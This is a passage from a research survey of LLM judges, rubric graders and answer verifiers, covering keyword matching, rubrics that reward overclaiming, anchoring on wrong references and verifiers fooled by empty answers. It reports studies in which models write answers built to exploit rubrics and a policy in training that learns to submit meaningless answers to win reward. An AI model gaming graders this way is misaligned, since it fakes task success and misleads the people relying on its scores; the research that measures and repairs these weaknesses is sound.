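*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a broad comparison by type but reports only accuracy by domain, without the easy and hard results. The table shows averages of these figures, excluding the paper's own model and one generative model that lacks domain scores. All values are percentages.

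| Benchmark | 3 prompted judges | 6 scalar models | 7 trained generative judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 85.0 | 88.9 | 81.8 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.3 | 64.8 | 70.4 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.7 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 65.8 | 60.6 | 74.1 |
| RM-Bench, code | 55.2 | 53.2 | 60.7 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 79.7 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

Scalar models lead on RewardBench and come last on RM-Bench. Almost all of the trained generative judges' advantage on RM-Bench comes from maths and code, and the two types are nearly level in chat and safety. A better ability to check answers would explain this at least as well as greater resistance to style. The comparison also omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which include the best scalar models in RMGAP.

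Part of the reversal may come from RewardBench itself. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation and favourable to reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. On its successor, RewardBench 2, the scalar models among the 22 judges that Huang and colleagues list average 71.7%, and the generative ones 71.8%.

### Why accuracy rankings and cue tests disagree

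The scalar models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B both score 71.5% on Long-form RewardBench, even though the first was twice as sensitive to the cues in JudgeBiasBench.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of a when neither response carries a cue, and a cue raises the chance of choosing the response that carries it by b. If exactly one response in each pair carries the cue, and it is the better one in a share p of the pairs, then

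accuracy = a + b(2p − 1)

A biased judge with a = 0.75 and b = 0.15 would score 0.81 if the better response carried the cue in 70% of pairs, ranking above an unbiased judge with a = 0.78. If the cue were equally common in better and worse responses, the biased judge would score 0.75, the same as it would without the bias. If the cue were always on the worse response, as in most of JudgeBiasBench, it would score 0.60.

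Accuracy rankings also depend on *a*, which reflects skills, such as solving maths problems, that may have little to do with *b*. Responding to style is part of the task in RMGAP, so a judge that ignored style completely would do no better than chance on RMGAP, even though it would pass a test for style bias.

Testing the same judge on original and altered inputs separates a from b more directly. *reWordBench* (2025) does this by transforming the inputs of RewardBench and measuring the drop in accuracy. Natural changes such as paraphrasing caused large drops, and some adversarial changes pushed reward models below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other transformations.

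## Rubric and checklist graders on fixed responses

Most judges in the benchmarks above apply their own criteria for a good response. A rubric grader is given a list of criteria and makes a smaller decision about each one. This may reduce the influence of length or tone on the result, but a response can also gain credit by appearing to meet criteria that it doesn't.

### How a rubric becomes a score

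Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine a grader's verdicts on the criteria with this formula:

score = [Σ w g (desirable features) + Σ |w| (1 − g) (undesirable features)] / Σ |w| (all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for undesirable features, and g is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. If every criterion is desirable and has the same weight, the score is the share of criteria the response meets.

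Suppose the question is why the sky is blue at midday and red at sunset. One response correctly explains scattering and the effect of the low sun but doesn't discuss violet light. Another says only, "Four things matter here: scattering, wavelength, the path of sunlight at sunset, and why the sky isn't violet." The table shows how a lenient and a strict grader might score the two.

| Criterion | Weight | List of terms, lenient grader | List of terms, strict grader | Sound explanation, either grader |
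|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains that sunlight crosses more air at sunset | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the sky does not look violet | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Claims that the sky reflects the sea | −2 | No | No | No |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The lenient grader scores the list higher than the explanation. This is **keyword matching**, giving credit because a response contains a criterion's terms, whether or not it does what the criterion requires. The strict grader gives the list 0.2 only because the list doesn't make the false claim about the sea, so a blank page would get the same score.

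The lenient grader is at fault here, because the criteria require explanations. If they required only mentions, such as "mentions scattering", the strict grader would also have to give the list full marks, and the rubric would be at fault. A rubric can also leave out something important. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital's name gives this response full marks.

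Real rubrics sometimes lead graders to match keywords. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) includes a physics criterion about using the conservation of mechanical energy. The detailed version adds that students could use terms such as "Energy", so a grader that gives credit for the word alone may be following its instructions.

Replacing the grader while keeping the rubric and responses fixed helps separate grader errors from flaws in the rubric. If the original grader gave credit to a bad response and a more accurate grader does not, the original grader was probably wrong. If both give the same credit, the rubric needs review.

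### Graders that credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used this approach on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. All the responses came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training on rubrics. The researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below are percentages of all verdicts on individual criteria.

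| Grader | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five graders gave too much credit more often than too little. On medical questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors raised the share of criteria marked as met by a net 36 percentage points. Size does not explain this leniency, since GPT-OSS-20B is smaller and wrongly credited about a seventh as many medical criteria. The three reference models can also be wrong, although Mahmoud and colleagues report that these models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

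These error rates do not show how much of the false credit comes from keyword matching. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted a separate collection of about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the grader inferred something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a topic match. Topic matches, the closest category to keyword matching, made up 21%. The responses came from policies trained against the graders, so the proportions may differ for ordinary responses.

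The grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) targets some of these errors by instructing the grader to credit a concept regardless of its wording, but not to fill in missing steps. Counting false credits with and without this instruction would show whether it helps.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested how judges' accuracy changes when a response echoes the rubric. They took 1,056 response pairs from 12 kinds of task, generated a rubric for each, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the worse response to fit the rubric without changing its meaning. Six judges scored the original and rewritten responses, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judges lost to the rewriting, calculated from the published accuracies.

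| Judge | Loss without rubric | Loss with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Rewriting the responses reduced every judge's accuracy more when the judge could see the rubric. On the original pairs, showing the rubric changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 points, but on the rewritten pairs it lowered accuracy for all six judges, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The smallest differences could be due to chance. Some of the rewriting may also have improved the responses, in which case a higher score would be correct.

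Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more vulnerable to this kind of rewriting. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were more vulnerable, but o4-mini's accuracy on the rewritten pairs was almost the same with and without the rubric.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, study rubrics written by language models for questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. An honest response has to explain the problem, while the question presses for a definite conclusion. The benchmark has 169 such tasks, each with a "certificate" that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The test has four steps:

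1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and evidence, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

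One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials and gives no such probability, but the rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, awards 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" because no trial exists. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The grader applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric wrongly treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

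Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks and on a set of 45 hard ones. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for six of the writers.

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks (%) | 45 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |

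The 150-task results are a better estimate of how often the rubrics fail on these questions. The researchers chose the hard tasks because attacks had succeeded against at least two of three earlier rubric writers, so high failure rates are expected there. Individual results also depend on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, some rubrics failed and others didn't on 27 of them.

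The rates depend even more on the model that checks the certificate. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the share of successful attacks was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate check, Opus agreed with a human rater on 38 of 40 answers, but the rater was one of the benchmark's authors. The true failure rate is therefore uncertain, although the other two checkers also judged all 15 of the attacks that Opus judged successful to be successful.

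Changing the grader had less effect. Qin and colleagues replaced Haiku with larger Claude models for 60 answers, and none of the outcomes changed. The test is small, since only 10 of the 60 answers violated the certificate, but it supports their view that the rubrics cause most of the failures.

Detailed criteria did not always help. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven writers did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly what to claim. But Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models also wrote specific criteria, and their rubrics did better than the generic one, so specificity alone does not explain the failures.

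Faulty rubrics can also work reasonably well when nobody is trying to exploit them. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. In 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the answer with the highest rubric score was honest in all 13. Across all 18 tasks, the highest-scoring answer was dishonest 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a randomly chosen answer. An evaluator who uses rubrics to compare ordinary responses may therefore see few of the failures that an attacker finds.

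Rubrics written by people have gaps too. Li and colleagues rewrote pieces of creative writing to exploit what human-written rubrics left out. Across five judges, scores rose by at least half a point in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 4% to 19% for unaltered texts. In role-play, where the rubric deducts points for specific faults, the rate of such rises about doubled for the two reasoning judges, from 15% to 30% for QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues describe the role-play effect as negligible, but that is true only of the three non-reasoning judges.

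### Order, wording and score labels

Position bias can affect a judge even when it scores one response at a time, because the judge can favour a position within the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats choosing a score as a multiple-choice question. Across six judges and four datasets, a score's position in the list of options affected how often the judge chose it. The order of the criteria in the prompt also mattered. An evaluator can reduce the effect of score position by repeating the grading with the options rearranged, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

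*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing the score labels or the order of the score descriptions shifts a judge's scores somewhat but does not greatly change their overall distribution. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with larger shifts. Individual scores can change even when the distribution is stable, because increases for some responses can offset decreases for others.

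The wording of a rubric can change scores even when its meaning stays the same. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work by Weng and colleagues in which minor changes to a rubric altered safety judges' verdicts of the same behaviour. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of paraphrasing rubrics produced by six methods, all designed to apply to many prompts. Even for the most stable method, the correlation between scores under the original and paraphrased rubrics was only 0.70. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because repeating a comparison with an unchanged rubric reversed the winner at least 14% of the time.

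When a judge considers several criteria together, a strong impression on one may raise its scores on the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has language models judge one criterion at a time in its main comparisons. Li and colleagues found that judges looking for up to 20 flaws in a role-play dialogue found no more than about 15 when they considered every criterion at once. Judging each criterion separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none.

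### Whether rubrics reduce older biases

An evaluator can test whether a rubric reduces length or tone bias by lengthening fixed responses or changing their tone, then having the same model judge them with and without the rubric. In Tapwal and colleagues' padding test, which is close to this design, judges that assessed four criteria were slightly more susceptible to padding than judges that gave a direct verdict. The criteria were general qualities such as completeness, so more specific criteria might do better.

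Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no sign that language models preferred longer answers when grading 24 questions from Taiwanese exams. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 520 characters long and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1. Neither model favoured its own answers when judging.

Within individual questions, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin argues that this is because they covered more of what the rubric required. That is plausible, but with only two families of answers, slightly weaker content in Sonnet's answers could have offset a small preference for length. Lin also did not repeat the length test without a rubric, so the study cannot show that the rubric removed a bias.

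The reliable grading may have come from the official answer rather than the criteria. On twelve questions, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 means that judges are interchangeable). Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares a rubric-guided judge with human raters. On essays with a single overall score, the correlation between score and length was 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.71 for human raters. The paper concludes that the model was less sensitive to length, but random variation in the model's scores would also weaken the correlation. On another set of essays, the model's scores correlated with length slightly more strongly than human scores did. Neither this comparison nor Lin's tested a change of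 tone.

There is better evidence that rubrics improve accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues added a rubric to the prompts of three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. They wrote separate rubrics for each subset of RewardBench, and the models still chose between two responses instead of scoring each criterion. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without a rubric, then with one.

| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
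|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 71.0 | 44.5 → 44.7 | 47.8 → 44.0 | 51.5 → 51.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 87.3 | 46.6 → 49.7 | 71.6 → 84.5 | 65.8 → 63.4 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 93.2 | 60.1 → 68.9 | 84.2 → 95.3 | 77.1 → 78.5 |

For the two larger models, the biggest gains were in safety, where the rubric also beat reasoning without a rubric. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with reasoning, which used more computation. The safety rubrics specify what a proper refusal contains and penalise both harmful detail and needless refusals. A model can solve a maths problem by reasoning, but it cannot work out such a policy from the question alone.

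The smallest model became less accurate on safety with the rubric, so a judge evidently needs some ability to use a rubric well. Above that level, a good marking scheme can make extra capability matter less. In Lin's exam study, raising a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6% of full marks, and more capable models gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones. Jayarao and colleagues did not repeat their bias tests with rubrics, so their accuracy gains do not show that the judges became less sensitive to surface cues.

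### Correcting individual criteria

Grading errors are easier to find and fix with a rubric than with a single overall score. In the ivermectin example, a reader can find the criterion that rewards "0.0%" and rewrite it. A scalar reward model that made the same mistake would return only a high number. Separate verdicts also let a reader check whether a grader makes most of its errors on a few badly worded criteria.

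Roy and colleagues searched for such criteria systematically. For each criterion, one model wrote responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's intent, and another checked whether they did. The researchers then edited the vulnerable criteria, for example by stating when they apply, what not to reward or when to cap the score. The share of attempts that both scored highly and violated the intent fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was a poor guide to robustness, because among the six methods of producing rubrics, the one with the highest agreement was not the hardest to exploit.

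Qin and colleagues also gave the rubric writer a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, which helped less reliably. On the 45 hard tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. Rubrics written directly from the certificates failed on none of the 45 tasks. This shows what a rubric can achieve when its writer already knows the limits of an honest answer, but the comparison favours these rubrics because the checker used the same certificates.

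RubricArmor, Yang and colleagues' method, looks for gaps in a rubric before anyone uses it. An attacker model writes a flawed response that meets every criterion. If a separate model confirms that the flaw is serious, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria. It repeats this for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three without an accepted revision.

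Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the initial rubrics to 77.1% after repair, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws. The number of criteria hardly increased, so the gain came mainly from better criteria. The repaired rubrics also beat the initial ones with five other grader models, which suggests that the improvement is not specific to GPT-4.1-mini.

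These tests use ordinary response pairs. To measure resistance to keyword matching and other exploits, Yang and colleagues would need to attack the finished rubrics with a new model and report how often the attacks succeed.

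## Graders that compare a response with a reference answer

A grader with a reference answer can mark a response by comparing the two, without solving the problem itself. The verdict is normally yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0 in training. In Lin's exam study, removing the marking criteria reduced judges' agreement only slightly, but removing the official answer as well reduced it much more.

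These graders are prone to two errors. **Anchoring** is relying too heavily on the reference, either by rewarding responses that resemble it or by following it when it is wrong. **False acceptance** is marking a response as correct when it is empty or irrelevant.

### How much a reference helps

Jayarao and colleagues switched off reasoning in their three Qwen3 judges and gave them a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges still had to choose between two responses. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first without the reference and then with it.

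| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 57.1 | 44.5 → 45.8 | 47.8 → 49.7 | 51.5 → 50.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 91.6 | 46.6 → 49.6 | 71.6 → 67.9 | 65.8 → 74.4 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 95.1 | 60.1 → 70.3 | 84.2 → 90.0 | 77.1 → 85.7 |

With a reference answer, the largest model gained about 10 points on Chat Hard and 9 on maths and code. Reasoning without a reference raised its scores more in both categories but used more computation. The smallest model became worse at easy chat comparisons when given a reference. Jayarao and colleagues do not explain the drop, but perhaps the model had trouble distinguishing the three texts. They caution that the benefit depends on the quality of the reference.

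These results do not show whether the judges used the content of the reference or favoured responses that sounded like Claude. Comparing two correct references with the same content but different wording would distinguish these explanations, but Jayarao and colleagues used only one reference per question. A scored reference, such as a sample essay marked 4 out of 5, could also pull other scores towards 4. Changing the sample essay's score but not its text would test for this.

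### When the reference is wrong

*AlignBench* (2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 followed a wrong reference answer when grading. The reference gave Japan, but the correct answer was India, which GPT-4 itself gave when asked the question directly.

A much larger experiment found mostly the opposite error. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For every question they prepared two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The graders' task was to accept whichever answer matched the reference in the prompt, so their accuracy with the replacement was

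accuracy = ½ × (share of matching answers accepted + share of original answers rejected)

A grader that rejected everything would score 50%. One that ignored the reference and went by the facts would score 0%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with the correct reference, then with the replacement. A random replacement is another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as another person's name. GPT-5 wrote the plausible replacements. SciQ consists of science questions, and PopQA consists mostly of "who" questions.

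| Grader | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 99.5 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.7 → 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 |

Most of the lost accuracy came from rejecting answers that matched the replacement. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was so far below 50% that it must also have accepted at least 28% of the original SciQ answers, even though they contradicted the reference in its prompt.

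Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges are substantially vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version. Merely prompting judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and neither did using larger models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset.

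To find the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge itself answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the replacement reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently compare a response with a reference, but they failed when the reference contradicted their own answer.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answer the question first and then use their own answer as the reference. This improved their verdicts when their answer was right but worsened them when it was wrong, because they penalised correct responses. A judge can therefore anchor on a wrong reference that agrees with its beliefs, and a self-generated reference provides no independent check on its knowledge.

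Overriding a reference is not always harmful. Some of the random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who was not a footballer as the best goalkeeper. Real references also contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of maths solutions. A knowledgeable judge might correct some of these, but overriding the reference would do harm where the facts have changed since the judge was trained or where the dataset deliberately departs from the facts.

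Conflicts are probably rare when the references are good. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct under another reading of the question.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

For maths questions, developers often use a rule-based verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. For example, an answer of 45° failed when the reference was π/4. On general science questions, one widely used program rejected more than half of the correct answers.

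A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it can also accept a response that contains no solution. Huang and colleagues took 471 maths problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of text that contained no solution, some meaningless and others written to mislead the verifier. The table shows how often nine of their 16 verifiers accepted these answers, on average and for the kind of text accepted most often.

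| Verifier | Reasons before verdict | Average accepted (%) | Highest for one kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 1.2 | 10.0 |
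| xVerify-3B | No | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All 14 generative verifiers accepted some of these answers. Huang and colleagues describe them all as highly vulnerable, but that description fits Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much better than Qwen2.5-72B. In training, though, a verifier's highest acceptance rate matters more than its average, because a policy needs only one kind of text that the verifier accepts.

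The two xVerify models resisted almost completely. Huang and colleagues call them "discriminative", meaning that the models output a verdict directly instead of reasoning first. The paper does not describe a scalar head, so the result is not evidence about scalar reward models.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a misleading answer can steer the text a reasoning verifier writes before its verdict, while a verifier that gives its verdict directly writes no such text. They also suggest that training on a yes/no decision focuses the model on what separates correct answers from incorrect ones, while a model that learns to write whole explanations may also pick up stylistic cues.

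The more robust verifiers are slightly less accurate. On responses that the rules had rejected, 90% of the answers accepted by xVerify-3B were correct, the same as for General-Verifier. But xVerify-3B accepted only 78% of the correct answers, compared with 86% for General-Verifier. When the rules checked every answer first, the difference shrank to less than 2 points on each of four datasets. xVerify-0.5B, the most robust verifier, accepted only 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed.

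### False acceptance by model

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide evidence against the first explanation. They tested ten very short responses that contained no solution on five datasets of maths and general questions. Their prompt for general-purpose judges required a bare yes or no, so these judges wrote no reasoning that a response could influence. Many of these judges still accepted the responses.

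The table gives the average false acceptance rate and the highest rate for any response on any dataset. The last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses with human labels. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest accepted | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
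| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 |

A grader that is accurate on ordinary responses can still make this error. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the empty responses and Multi-sub RM accepted about one in a hundred. The rates also depend on the questions: Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% on a general dataset and 28.2% on problems from the AIME maths competition.

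Multi-sub RM supports the second explanation, that training on verdicts produces the resistance. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 direct verdicts that a teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, had given on real attempts at questions. Multi-sub RM's rate is far below that of Qwen2.5-7B and even further below the teacher's. Because the teacher is usually right about real attempts, its verdicts did not pass on its tendency to accept empty responses. However, the specialised judges used their own prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

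Gupta and Joshi find that language models acting as verifiers generally lean towards accepting responses, although some lean towards rejecting them. They cite El Mansouri and colleagues, who found that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family.

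### Whether larger judges are safer

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its ordinary verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10), so it was useless as a verifier. False acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But in Huang and colleagues' test, the average false acceptance rate for the general Qwen2.5 models fell from 6.2% at 1.5 billion to 1.2% at 72 billion. Both sets of results fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that larger judges are not reliably safer.

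The prompt may explain much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on two judges without the question, giving them only the response and the reference. Each cell gives the average false acceptance rate in per cent, first with the question and then without it.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General, multi-subject | 51.4 → 4.9 | 9.0 → 0.2 |
| General, open-ended | 62.3 → 50.1 | 15.2 → 2.3 |
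| School maths | 87.6 → 0.0 | 12.8 → 0.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 78.7 → 2.8 | 22.1 → 6.1 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 54.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 0.0 |

In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues gave untrained verifiers a prompt that omitted the question and told them to reject nonsense. If they kept this prompt for the test with empty answers, it would explain Qwen2.5-72B's low rate. It would also weaken their finding that fine-tuning made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B more vulnerable, because the verifiers trained for the task did receive the question. The xVerify models also received the question, which makes their resistance more impressive.

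Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude do this. The hypothesis fits the effect of removing the question, and it would explain why Qwen2.5-72B was fooled less often on AIME problems, which are harder to solve, than on school maths. Lee and colleagues found a similar failure, in which judges relied on their own answer when they should have compared two texts.

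Self-solving cannot be the whole cause. Llama-3-8B accepted 82.0% of the empty responses on AIME problems, though it can probably solve few of those problems. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses on open-ended questions when it could not see the question. Removing the question is also not always practical, because a grader often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

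**Reasoning** had no consistent effect when Zhao and colleagues prompted four judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The Llama averages with reasoning are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Direct verdict, accepted (%) | Reasoning and voting, accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 |
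| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 |

Reasoning tripled the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, as Huang and colleagues' explanation would predict, but lowered it for the other three models. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 82.0% to 7.9% on AIME problems. The voting changed along with the reasoning, so these results don't separate their effects.

### What happens in training

Huang and colleagues used several verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B. Rules checked each answer first, and a model verifier checked it again only if the rules rejected it. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in per cent after training on two maths datasets and one general science dataset. The maths figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the science figures are from GPQA-Diamond alone.

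| Verifier | Maths, DeepScaleR | Maths, Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on correct verification examples. This made it more accurate on fixed responses, raising its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the rules had rejected. But in training, the policy learned to exploit the verifier on all three datasets. On DeepScaleR, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell, because the policy had begun to submit meaningless answers. The maths figures come from the best point in each run, so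 they exclude the later collapse. On science questions, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

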